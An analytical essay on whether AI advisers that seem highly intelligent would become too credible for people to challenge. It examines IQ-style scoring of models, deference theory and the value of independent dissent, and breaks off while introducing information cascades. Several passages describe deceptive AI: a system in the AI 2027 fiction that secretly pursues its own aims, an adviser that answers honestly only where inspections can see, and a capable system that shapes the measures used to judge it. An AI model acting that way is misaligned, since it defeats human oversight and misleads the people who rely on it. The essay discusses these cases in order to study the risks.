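# Whether highly intelligent AI systems would become too credible for people to challenge

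## The argument and its four steps

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, and many people now use them as advisers, asking for a diagnosis, a reading of a contract or a ruling in a family argument. Here, an AI adviser means an AI system that gives an answer or recommendation which a person is free to accept or reject. The systems behind the chatbots also do very well in exams, often better than nearly everyone who takes them, and their developers publish the results.

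Some people worry about where this leads. Once a system seems far more intelligent than any human being, they expect the public to stop contesting what it tells them, so that disagreement dies away even where the system is wrong. The popular form of the worry often comes with an IQ level attached, as though there were a score above which nobody would dare to argue. As an argument, it has four steps:

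1. Superior performance: an AI system outperforms people on tests whose results anyone can see.
2. General credibility: people generalise from those results and treat the system as credible on every question, including questions that no test covered.
3. Individual deference: people stop checking or contesting the system's answers, even when they have good grounds to.
4. Loss of public dissent: disagreeing in public becomes costly or pointless, so the system's errors, or the views of whoever controls it, go uncorrected.

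The step from test results to general credibility looks weakest. AI Myths notes in *Superintelligence is coming soon* that a basic calculator is already superintelligent by some definitions, because it far exceeds any human at arithmetic, yet people don't consult it on other subjects. Skill across many subjects is better evidence. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares two siblings, one better at a single skill and the other at two thousand, and concludes that it would be a little silly to call them equal. Someone who has watched a system excel at law, mathematics and programming likewise has a fair reason to expect a good answer to the next question. But that reason doesn't extend to every question, because tests with visible results mostly use questions whose answers somebody can check,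 unlike the question of whether a town should close its library.

### How each step can fail alone

For example, a crack might appear above the stairwell of an old apartment block. One resident uploads photographs of it to a chatbot, which replies that the crack is cosmetic and can wait, when it is actually structural. If all four steps hold, the residents know that the chatbot does well in examinations, assume that it also understands walls, and don't hire a surveyor. When someone at the residents' association meeting says that the crack looks worse than last year, the others roll their eyes.

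Now suppose the chatbot is mediocre and has never outperformed anyone, but it writes confidently and has a large advertising budget. The residents may still trust it, because poor test results protect only the people who hear about them.

The residents might instead know the examination results but draw no general conclusion from them. They think the chatbot is good on law but doubt it on masonry, and they act on its answer anyway because it is free and a surveyor charges several hundred euros. They have stopped checking without believing that the chatbot is a superior mind. A survey showing that they distrust AI on building matters would not reveal that they had stopped checking.

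Everyone could also regard the chatbot as formidable, yet two residents inspect the crack themselves and decide that the answer is wrong. Neither speaks at the meeting, because the chair has already laughed at somebody for arguing with a computer. Each goes home thinking that nobody else had doubts. In this case, step 3 fails but step 4 holds.

In the reverse case, all the residents defer to the chatbot, but contradicting it carries no penalty in this association. A builder visiting her sister looks up at the lintel and says it is failing, and the association calls a surveyor the next morning. Near-universal deference does little harm here because one person who doesn't defer can speak up and be heard.

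The four steps therefore depend on each other less than the argument suggests. Evidence against one step does not rule out the conclusion, because AI systems could become too credible to challenge for other reasons. High test scores are evidence for only one of the steps.

### Credibility, deference and dissent

Credibility is how likely people think a source is to be right, and accuracy is how often it is right. A source can seem more or less credible than its accuracy justifies. The residents in the example overrelied on their adviser, meaning they followed it when it was wrong. Underreliance, which is rejecting an adviser when it is right, also does harm, so a society would have no reason to be proud of its independence if it ignored good machine advice.

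Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has told two contrasting stories about this gap. In July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he recalled a survey in which academic experts guessed that half the answers of GPT-3, an early model, were fabrications. He put the true rate at 0.1 per cent or less. That October, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, he said that users had consistently named ChatGPT their most trusted product from a big technology company, even when it made things up much more often. Altman sells the product, he cited no source for either claim, and 0.1 per cent looks far too low. But both stories could be true in outline if experts underestimated the systems' accuracy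 and ordinary users trusted them too much.

Some of that trust may have little to do with performance. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, so that users go by what sounds right instead of what the evidence supports. The paper distinguishes this from automation bias, the tendency to over-trust automated recommendations, and from mistaking a system for an expert. If the paper is right, someone who has never heard of a system's test scores can still believe its answer because it reads as finished and shows no doubt.

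Deference means adopting a source's answer because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons. Persuasion means changing someone's mind through the content of a message. A person who would still agree if the reasons were removed is deferring. Deference can be reasonable, since everyone has epistemic authorities, sources whose judgement on a subject they have reason to rank above their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence should count as one. But deference has its own risks, such as what *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) calls "AI infallibility bias", in which users assume that the system has already taken their own reasons into account.

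The difference matters in politics. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns against AI systems that produce a consensus without human deliberation and those that manufacture one through persuasion. In either case, people may agree without the civic learning that, according to the paper, makes agreement binding. But the two risks require different protections, because a rule against manipulative messages would not help citizens who simply ask for the answer and accept it.

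Finally, dissent means stating disagreement to others, not just doubting in private, so a poll of what people believe cannot measure it. In *There is no oracle*, Henderson describes online debates in which one party settles the matter with "the AI says" and treats a refusal to accept the answer as a kind of impiety. He is alluding to Socrates, who kept asking questions after Apollo's oracle had spoken. His observation is about how people behave in debates and does not show a trend in public opinion.

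In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of how advanced AI might develop, critics of a widely trusted system become "the butt of jokes". The critics are right, since the system secretly pursues its own aims. They are free to repeat their arguments, but others reply that nothing bad has happened so far, and many people who were suspicious become less so after long conversations with the system. The story isn't evidence, but it shows that step 4 could happen without any restriction on free speech.

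### Who has voiced the concern

Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher made an early version of the argument in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, they observed that ChatGPT's answers have no explanation of where they came from, no identifiable author and no apparent motive or bias. Readers who distrust a chatbot therefore have a harder time knowing what to discount than readers who distrust a newspaper or a minister.

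Altman gave the best-known version at the Federal Reserve conference. An audience member asked what kept him up at night, and he named three "scary categories". The first two were an enemy who gets superintelligence first and a system that escapes its makers' control. In the third, the models "kind of accidentally take over the world" by becoming so ingrained in society, and so much smarter than people, that people have to rely on them without understanding them. Altman compared this to chess. He said that after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human and a machine playing together did better than either alone for a few months, until the machines grew so strong that the human only made the play worse. He then imagined a US president who cannot do better than follow the recommendation of "ChatGPT-7" but cannot really understand it either. His present-day example was young people who tell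 ChatGPT everything and do whatever it says, which he called really common without giving figures.

These remarks cover less of the four-step argument than they seem to. Altman granted that following the system might be the right decision in any individual case. He worried about a society that had handed over a large part of its decisions to a system it could not understand, and he did not talk about critics falling silent. Earlier in the same conversation, he gave a counterexample to step 3. He said that ChatGPT is a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he would not entrust his own medical fate to it without a human doctor involved. He asked whether anyone in the room would rather have the chatbot, and the transcript records nobody saying yes.

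Gross (2025), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has life-altering potential*, reported that the reliance scenario concerned Altman most, although Altman did not rank it first in the July transcript. By October he ranked it first, telling the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that accidental takeover was "much scarier and more interesting" than the usual two dangers. He now described a different mechanism, persuasion, in which the whole world talks to one model, the model keeps learning from the world, and it subtly convinces people of something that nobody intended. Cowen replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. This is a fair objection to the October version but hardly applies to the July one, since a president who follows advice without understanding it has not weighed any argument.

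*Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse*, originally titled "Beware epistemic collapse", makes a related case. It responds to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), in which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a period when AI produces a century of progress in about a decade. They expect "epistemic disruption". Machines that argue better than humans for any view might lead people into more false beliefs, or might make them stubborn and sceptical of all arguments, including sound ones. The essay argues that this is too mild and predicts a breakdown in how humanity decides what is true.

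In the essay's fictional vignette, that breakdown looks like a mix of overreliance and underreliance rather than universal deference. A teacher's brother embraces every revelation from an AI system, her best friend rejects them all as manipulation, and most people swing between the two. The brother fits step 3, but step 4 fails because a society this divided has plenty of dissent.

The author has since added a note that much of the language was "overly dramatic and not carefully reasoned enough". The author remains 70 per cent confident in an epistemic collapse of some kind during an intelligence explosion, but only 30 per cent confident in the essay's specific claims, so the retraction covers the tone and the details but not the main forecast. In an update of March 2026, the author is more hopeful and thinks that society will probably avoid the collapse if it adopts the tools for collective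 reasoning that the research organisation Forethought has described. A reader had objected in a comment that everybody already defers by default on a huge range of questions. Few people, for example, have checked that the Earth goes round the Sun; they trust the community that did. The same reader held that it will always be possible, if laborious, to examine a source's reasoning and to warn others when it is bad. This is a good answer only as long as some people still check and others still listen, and according to steps 3 and 4 they would not.

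In August 2025 Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, an American think tank, argued in The Washington Times (2025) that Altman's third scenario might already have arrived, because the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had said that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. But Kristersson had also said that he asks them whether his government should think the complete opposite, which suggests he was testing his views rather than deferring to the tools. People also openly objected to his use of AI. The newspaper Aftonbladet attacked him for it, and other critics protested that they had not voted for ChatGPT.

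None of these people named an IQ. The version with an IQ threshold appears to have no authoritative source and circulates informally, in conversation and online. One participant in the forum thread *AI and a new form of appeal to authority*, for example, worries that people look on AI systems as "super-intellects", but gives no number. The *Superintelligence FAQ* includes a figure of IQ 340, but only as shorthand for how capable machines might be by 2190 if progress were slow, which is a separate matter from whether anybody would believe them. It is also unclear what an IQ would mean for an AI system, since IQ scores rank people against other people, and an IQ-equivalent is only the score a human would get for the same test answers.

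### With and without an intent to mislead

The argument applies even if neither the system nor anybody behind it means harm. An honest adviser that is nearly always right would gain credibility from its record, people would stop checking its advice, and nobody would catch its occasional errors.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes a political form of this problem. The institutions that hold experts to account rest on the assumption that experts and their overseers have roughly comparable cognitive abilities. If a central bank explains itself badly, it still has to answer to a legislature, and politicians can still replace its head, so the other checks still work when one is weak. But all of these checks depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves. When overseers cannot judge an AI system's performance, Rost argues,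 the checks weaken together, even if the system is honestly trying to fulfil its mandate.

For Rost, the gap in ability becomes "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to keep the checks working, but Rost sets no sharp threshold for this. The point depends as much on the overseers and their tools as on the system, which is a reason to doubt that any single IQ figure could mark it. The argument is conceptual and concerns a hypothetical system with formal powers, so it cannot show that people will defer to an adviser they are free to ignore. Rost also borrows the philosopher David Estlund's caution that superior knowledge does not by itself confer authority, so a citizen may accept that a system knows best and still deny that it should decide.

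If a system serves a dishonest owner, its errors fall where the owner gains, rather than where the system happens to be weak, as an honest system's would. A good record is then no longer reassuring, because the system could tell the truth wherever people can check and mislead them only where they cannot. Rost adds that a far more capable system could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it.

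*AI 2027* includes a deliberate case of this kind. A small group of executives and security staff could secretly instruct the systems to be loyal to them, while the government and consumers learn to trust those systems and build them into everything. Nobody in the story does this, because some of the people who could do it fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them, and because the systems' reasoning has become readable enough to make such a loyalty hard to conceal.

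Kendal argues in The Washington Times that if officials defer to an AI system, power passes from voters to the few companies and engineers who design, train and adjust it. This could happen even if those people are sincere and aren't plotting to take power. Newspaper owners have long had similar influence, though they have usually had rivals to contradict them.

Honest mistakes and deception need different remedies. If the residents' association sent every tenth answer to a surveyor, it would catch an honest adviser's mistakes at a fairly predictable rate. But an adviser that meant to deceive, and could tell which answers the surveyor would see, would pass every inspection by answering those correctly.

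## What an IQ level could mean for a machine

To set IQ scores, test publishers give the same questions to a sample of the population, rank the results and fit the ranking to a bell curve with an average of 100. On most tests the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of people is one standard deviation above the average and scores 115, regardless of how many questions they answered correctly. In general the score is 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the average, and the bell curve determines how rare each score is.

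| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 195 | 6.33 | 1 in 8.3 billion |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

In a world of 8 billion people, about one person would have an IQ of 195 or higher, so that is roughly the highest rank a human can hold. An IQ of 200 would require a population more than nine times as large, and no publisher could set a human norm for a score that nobody has. In practice, publishers run out of data for norms at much lower scores. A sample of 2,500 people should include three or four above 145 and most likely nobody above 160. Scot Morris wrote in Omni magazine in 1985, in a text adapted in *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, that one or two questions may separate a score of 145 from one of 150.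 The scale also varies between tests. Where the standard deviation is 16, about one person in 11,300 has an IQ of 160 or higher.

A rank also doesn't show how far apart the competitors are. A car entered in a marathon would finish first, and doubling its speed wouldn't change its rank. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against assuming that equal steps on the IQ scale are equal steps in ability. The IQ of 340 in the *Superintelligence FAQ* would be a rank of one in about 10^57 people, roughly the number of atoms in the Sun.

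### Scores on tests written for people

An AI system can still take a human test and receive an IQ-equivalent. The best-known scores come from Tracking AI, a website run by the journalist Maxim Lott. For his public test he uses Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which anyone can take online. It has 35 visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing shape from six options. The time limit is 25 minutes, and there is no penalty for guessing. Scores range from 85 to 145, and Mensa Norway warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

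In the March 2024 post *AIs ranked by IQ*, Lott recalled that GPT-4 had been "unscoreable" until he put the puzzles into words, after which it scored 85. According to Bug.hr's *Najpametniji AI modeli 2026* (2026), Tracking AI still gives text models written descriptions of the puzzles and shows vision models the original pictures. Whoever writes a description has already picked out the shapes that matter, so a text model skips part of the work a person has to do.

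The test questions and answers may also be in the models' training data. To check for this, Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept it offline, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test and 116 on the unpublished one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. About one person in 120 scores at least 136, and about one in 7 scores at least 116.

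The 20-point difference may come from models having seen the answers, but the unpublished test might also be harder, or Lott might convert its results to IQ differently. A uniformly harder test should lower every model's score by roughly the same amount, yet in CryptoSlate's figures Meta's Llama 4 Maverick lost 9 points between the two tests and OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 31. This could suggest that some models had seen more of the public test than others. It could also be noise, since each score is an average of seven attempts and Tracking AI published no margin of error.

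By April 2026 the best public score was 145, the highest that Mensa Norway's test can award. Ekonomim's *En akıllı yapay zeka hangisi?* lists two models at that score, Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and the vision version of GPT-5.4 Pro. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* gave the GPT model a score of 150, but Mensa Norway's own scale doesn't go that high. Any system that answers all 35 puzzles correctly gets 145, however much more it could do, so this test cannot produce the very high IQ that the popular worry assumes.

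The top score on the unpublished test that spring was 130, according to Money.bg's *Какво е IQ-то на различните модели изкуствен интелект* (2026). In July, two versions of GPT-5.6 reached 136 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 130, according to ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026). In fifteen months, the best score on the unpublished test had risen to 136, the same as o3's earlier score on the public test.

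Memorised answers to the Mensa puzzles can't explain that climb. The models may have learnt the general style from similar puzzles elsewhere, as Tracking AI acknowledges, and each run of a commercial model sends the secret questions to the company that operates it. Even so, exposure most likely inflated the early scores on the public test while the models also got much better at this kind of puzzle. Jaš (2025) analysed results from both tests and also found a steep rise, with recent models often in the top tenth of the human range.

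Other people have built IQ scales for machines without using an IQ test. The entrepreneur Ryan Shea's site AI IQ converts benchmark results on four dimensions into one estimated score, and in May 2026 it placed GPT-5.5 near 136, according to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* (2026). *AI benchmarking site maps LLMs on a human IQ scale* reports that the site describes its use of human IQ as a metaphor.

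*What AI scores while we can still keep score* bases IQ levels on rarity instead. About one American in 600 qualifies each year for a well-known mathematics competition, which corresponds to a "Math-IQ" of 144. A perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad is a one-in-8-million result, which corresponds to 177, and the post credits several AI systems with at least that level after the 2026 Olympiad. The arithmetic is right, but most of those 8 million people never trained for the Olympiad or took its exams. The figure measures how rare the achievement is, and would fall if more schools prepared students for the Olympiad.

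### Strange intelligence

Even if a system's IQ score of 136 came from flawless testing, people would read too much into it, because they know what that score usually means in a person. Someone who scores 136 can almost certainly also count the chairs in a room and follow a story. The score predicts these other abilities because people's abilities tend to go together, and nobody has shown that a machine's abilities go together in the same way.

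Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this objection at length in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broad range of goals and environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, with no natural way to weight them. Anyone who reduces performance across them to a single number has to choose the weights, and someone else could choose different weights with as much justification and get a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others, and sometimes makes errors in its best subjects that few people would make. Programs that beat every human at a board game have lost games through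 such errors.

In Tracking AI's results, some models score very differently depending on whether the puzzles are given in words or pictures. Ekonomim's table shows Claude 4.6 Opus scoring 130 with words and 82 with pictures. GPT-5.4 Pro scores 73 with words and 145 with pictures, although a gap that large may come from a fault in how the test was set up. The set-up can affect a score as much as the model does. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with one set of supporting software and 62.7 per cent with the test organisers' neutral version.

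The choice of weights can also affect which model ranks first. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, gives knowledge work, coding, science and general questions a quarter of its index each. With those weights, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 58 points to 57 in October 2026, but a modest change in the weights could reverse that lead. The company now bases 60 per cent of the index on private questions or withheld answers, which helps limit models' prior exposure to the test material but leaves the weighting as arbitrary as before.

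Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake no more proves low ability than a high IQ score proves broad ability. They don't claim that AI systems are unintelligent, and they point out that nobody takes optical illusions as proof that people are stupid. Their argument is weaker when a system does well on hundreds of unrelated tests, but it is strong against trusting a system's advice about a crack in a wall because of its score on one IQ test. People may trust the advice anyway, and the familiar "IQ" label probably encourages them to.

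### Whether influence rises with intelligence

The worry also assumes that a more intelligent source has more influence, which is only partly true among people. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a theory of how intelligence affects influence within a group. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) describes the theory as a series of models.

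In the simplest model, people accept anyone they recognise as a better problem-solver. A leader's influence is then the share of the group who are less intelligent than the leader, which is 50 per cent for someone of average intelligence, 84 per cent at one standard deviation above average and 98 per cent at two. Above the average, each extra IQ point adds less influence than the one before, but never reduces it.

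The next model adds that people can't follow someone who is more than about one standard deviation above them. A third also counts potential critics, the members who are more intelligent than the leader. If Φ(z) is the share of the group below a leader who stands z standard deviations above its average, net influence is:

[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

The first bracket is the share of people who rank below the leader but can still understand what the leader says, and the second is the share who can find fault with it. The difference between the two is greatest at z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is an IQ of 118 or 119 in a group that averages 100. Simonton's final model replaces the population's average with the group's own, so the ideal leader's IQ rises with the group's average.

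Under the formula, a very intelligent machine would have either hardly any influence or nearly all of it, depending on how well it explains itself. Net influence peaks at about 19 per cent of the group. At IQ 160 it is about 0.1 per cent because almost nobody can follow the source, even though only one person in 31,600 is left to criticise it. If a machine at that level could make everyone understand it, comprehension would no longer be a limit and its net influence would be close to 100 per cent.

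Antonakis and colleagues tested the theory on 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies. About 2,900 subordinates, peers and superiors anonymously rated the managers on behaviour such as inspiring people and setting strategy. Only 171 of the managers had scores on the Wonderlic, a 12-minute intelligence test. After allowing for personality, age, sex, company, country and year, the researchers found that ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. They had predicted a peak at 124, and the difference was within sampling error. The curve appeared in eight of the ten kinds of effective leadership they measured. They had also expected managers at both extremes of intelligence to get the worst ratings for ineffective leadership, but those managers did not.

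There is little evidence at the high IQs that matter most for machines. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and if their scores roughly followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 were above 130. The highest score converts to an IQ of 146. The researchers also fitted a parabola, which has to fall after its peak, so with so few cases at the top, a relationship that levels off could look like a decline. They still found the curve after several checks for outliers, but those checks can't make up for the lack of managers with very high scores.

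The sample also has a selection problem, because everyone in it was a middle manager and the companies may already have promoted the most intelligent and persuasive people out of that group. Antonakis and colleagues cite research in which people from the top 1 per cent of intelligence were heavily overrepresented among the heads of Fortune 500 companies, and they expect a much higher peak for chief executives, or perhaps no peak at all. A manager with an IQ of 140 who is still in the middle ranks may be unusual. The researchers correctly add that the narrow range of scores should have made a curve harder to detect, but this does not make the remaining high scorers typical.

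Leadership ratings also do not measure deference, since none of the raters had to say whether they would accept a manager's answer without checking it. Antonakis and colleagues note that historians rate the more intelligent US presidents as better at the job, while the most intelligent took office with the narrowest margins. In Simonton's theory, the ideal gap also grows when a group cares more about getting a task done than about its social needs. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract mostly wants the task done, so even under this theory, the peak would probably be higher for an AI adviser than for a manager.

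The peak in influence might not apply to machines. The theory assumes that very intelligent leaders don't simplify what they say, because doing so might sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if a leader did simplify and everyone accepted the message, influence would keep rising with intelligence, as in the first model. A manager usually has to address a whole meeting at once, but a chatbot talks to people separately, so it can give a surveyor the load calculation and a tenant a simple drawing without either needing to see the other's version. Experiments that vary how intelligent an AI adviser seems test more directly whether the peak applies.

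### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers who want to regulate very capable systems also need to define which systems a law would cover. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a US ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, does not mention IQ. The bill's definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

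The first part has the difficulty that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. The summary does not specify how many domains make a broad range, or whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert. Systems already on sale might qualify if it means an average adult, but if it means the best expert in each field, an extremely dangerous system could fail to qualify because it is poor at some ordinary task. The second part would cover such a system, provided that someone could establish its abilities before it used them. Sanders and Casar would assign monitoring to a new federal agency and pause advanced AI development until that agency had rules and a review process.

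The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a threshold that is easier to check. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A developer can count these operations, but the count is only a rough guide to ability, since better methods produce more capable models with the same amount of computing.

Both definitions concern what a system can do or how much computing went into it, so neither would cover a mediocre chatbot, even if millions of people had stopped questioning it.

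## When deferring is rational and what it costs a group

People may have good reason to stop arguing with an AI adviser. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a principle of epistemic deference, which says that humans should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs would probably be truer than theirs on most topics. He was discussing how to choose such a system's goals. Because its makers might be wrong about what they want or what is morally right, he preferred to leave part of that thinking to the machine rather than build in their mistakes.

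The principle applies only to a system that really does know better, and people still have to work out whether a particular chatbot is one. It also covers only what people should believe, so someone could accept it, act on the machine's answer and still tell others about their doubts. A group needs to hear those doubts even when each person would do well to set them aside.

### Why yielding usually pays

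Suppose a resident of the apartment block with the cracked stairwell answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a crack is structural, and is right 70 per cent of the time. The AI adviser is right 95 per cent of the time. Their errors are independent, so the adviser is equally likely to be wrong whether the resident is right or wrong. The adviser is right and the resident wrong on 28.5 per cent of questions (0.95 × 0.3), and the resident is right and the adviser wrong on 3.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.7). When they disagree, the adviser is therefore right 89 per cent of the time. If the adviser's accuracy rises to 99 per cent, it is right in 98 per cent of disagreements.

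A resident who tossed a coin in every disagreement would be right 82.5 per cent of the time, which is better than never deferring (70 per cent) but much worse than always deferring (95 per cent). The philosopher Joseph Raz used this "track-record argument" to defend authority in general, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. On her view, known as preemption, an authority's judgement replaces a person's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them.

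Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, has suggested that people could do better than the authority by deferring except when they are certain that it is wrong. This works only if their certainty is a good guide, because the resident must be right in more than half of the disagreements where they overrule the adviser. In a disagreement picked at random, they have an 11 per cent chance of being right. A resident who could reliably tell when they were right would know more than the adviser about those questions, and would have no reason to defer on them.

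A better objection to preemption uses the example of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's judgement replaces all the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no way to recognise that the advice is mad. Defenders of deference reply that the patient should stop treating the doctor as an authority on this point. The patient may be 99 per cent sure that the doctor knows best about medicine, but should be even surer that nobody ought to take 4,000 pills an hour. This reply is sensible, but it means conceding that the patient still relies partly on their own knowledge when deciding whether to defer.

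Most cases are less extreme, and people are seldom certain that an adviser knows better than they do. One way to allow for this is a weighted average, where c is how sure the person is that the adviser is the better judge of the question:

new belief = c × adviser's probability + (1 − c) × own probability

For example, the adviser might put the probability that the crack in the wall is cosmetic at 95 per cent, while the resident puts it at 30. A resident who is 90 per cent sure that the adviser is the better judge of masonry should move to 88.5 per cent. One who is only 50 per cent sure should move to 62.5. The resident should disregard their own opinion only if they are certain that the adviser is the better judge, and a chatbot's results on law exams can't justify that certainty about masonry.

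The average gives the wrong answer when the resident knows something the adviser doesn't, for example that the crack has widened since last winter. The resident should then believe what the adviser would conclude with that information. The resident may have to guess what a human expert would conclude, but a chatbot's user can usually type in the missing fact and read the new answer. If the adviser has already allowed for the widening, adjusting its answer again would count the same evidence twice.

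### Keeping one's own reasons

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Benjamin Lange rejects preemption for AI systems and defends a "total evidence" view, on which a system's answer is one reason among others, though often a strong one. In his version, people defer to a proven system by default, but not when the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or the person has reasons that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

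Lange and Zagzebski therefore give much the same advice in ordinary cases and differ in the exceptions. The exception for unconsidered reasons is the most useful and the easiest to abuse, because nearly everyone who disagrees with an expert thinks the expert has missed something. The exceptions for bias and recurring errors help only if somebody notices the bias or the errors. A homeowner who asks about one crack and gets one answer can't spot a pattern, but newspapers, regulators and other users might if they still compare answers with results.

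Lange's stronger argument is that AI systems lack the signs that can reveal when a human expert is out of their depth, such as hesitating, contradicting themselves or breaking the methods of their profession. He adds that these systems offer no reasons to replace the ones a user gives up by deferring. This fits a program that labels X-rays better than it fits today's chatbots, which produce reasons for almost anything. But those reasons may not be what led to the answer, so a user who finds them convincing has learnt less than it seems. By Lange's standards, few current systems deserve default deference. Narrow medical-imaging systems come closest, if they have passed rigorous clinical trials and doctors have a way to question odd results.

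Another position, "epistemic heed", is that people should reason through a question as far as they can, then compare their conclusion with the machine's and take any difference seriously. Its defenders start from Aristotle's view that living well consists partly in exercising judgement, and that judgement needs practice. They would recommend heed even with a perfect superintelligence. The obvious objection is that heeding a correct answer takes longer than adopting it and makes the answer no more correct. The defenders reply that people also walk to places they could reach faster by car, because walking is good for them.

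This is a weak reply about individual accuracy, because a resident who thinks hard about the wall and then adopts the adviser's answer is right exactly as often as one who adopts it at once. But the resident who thought first also has an independent opinion to report, which other people can use.

### What a count of dissenters can reveal

If 101 residents, each right 70 per cent of the time and with independent errors, write down their answers before they see the adviser's, about 30 of them will disagree with the adviser when it is right and about 71 when it is wrong. These numbers vary from question to question with a standard deviation of less than 5. Counting the disagreements therefore makes it easy to tell when the adviser is wrong, even though none of the 71 could prove it and each of them, knowing only their own answer, would be sensible to defer.

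This is an application of the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The majority of the 101 residents is wrong on about one question in 77,000. If they all defer instead, the group is wrong whenever the adviser is, which is one question in 20 if the adviser is 95 per cent accurate and one in 100 if it is 99 per cent accurate. Even a majority vote of 17 independent residents would be right more often than the 95 per cent adviser.

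A more accurate adviser also raises the bar for dissent surprisingly little:

| Adviser's accuracy | Adviser right when it disagrees with one resident | Residents whose independent answers it outweighs | Dissenters out of 101 that make it more likely wrong than right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 79% | 2.6 | 52 |
| 95% | 89% | 3.5 | 53 |
| 99% | 98% | 5.4 | 54 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 8.2 | 55 |

The third column compares the logarithms of the odds. An adviser with accuracy a carries as much weight as ln(a / (1 − a)) ÷ ln(0.7 / 0.3) residents. Because the logarithm grows slowly, cutting an adviser's error rate from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent adds the weight of fewer than five residents. The same improvement lowers a single dissenter's chance of being right from 11 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

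A resident can therefore act on the adviser's answer and still vote against it. A resident who has to decide alone tonight whether to use the stairs should go by the adviser's answer. When voting, the same resident should give the association their own answer, because it learns nothing from 101 copies of the adviser's.

All of this assumes that people's errors are independent, but they are often correlated because people read the same news, went to similar schools and share the same intuitions. If the correlation between any two residents' errors is just 0.1, the share of the 101 who get a question right varies about as much as it would among nine independent people. Their majority is then right roughly 90 per cent of the time, less often than the adviser.

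Questions that most people get wrong are even more damaging. Suppose each resident is right 80 per cent of the time on four-fifths of questions, but only 30 per cent of the time on the remaining fifth because of a common misconception. Each resident is still right 70 per cent of the time overall. But the majority is now almost always wrong on the misleading questions, so it is right only about 80 per cent of the time, and the residents would do much better if they all deferred to the adviser, which is right 95 per cent of the time. Disagreement from most residents is also no longer good evidence that the adviser is wrong. If the adviser's errors are spread evenly across both kinds of question, it is right in 83 per cent of the cases where most residents disagree with it.

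An AI adviser might also share people's misconceptions because it learnt from their writing. If it gets the same misleading questions wrong as they do, only about 30 of the 101 people will object when it is wrong, the same number as object when it is right in the original example. The number of dissenters deserves most weight when people have separate evidence, such as what each has seen on their own landing, and least when they all rely on the same hunch.

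### Answering in a queue

The residents wrote down their answers before hearing anyone else's, but at a real meeting people speak in turn. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how much a group can lose this way, even if everyone reasons well. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

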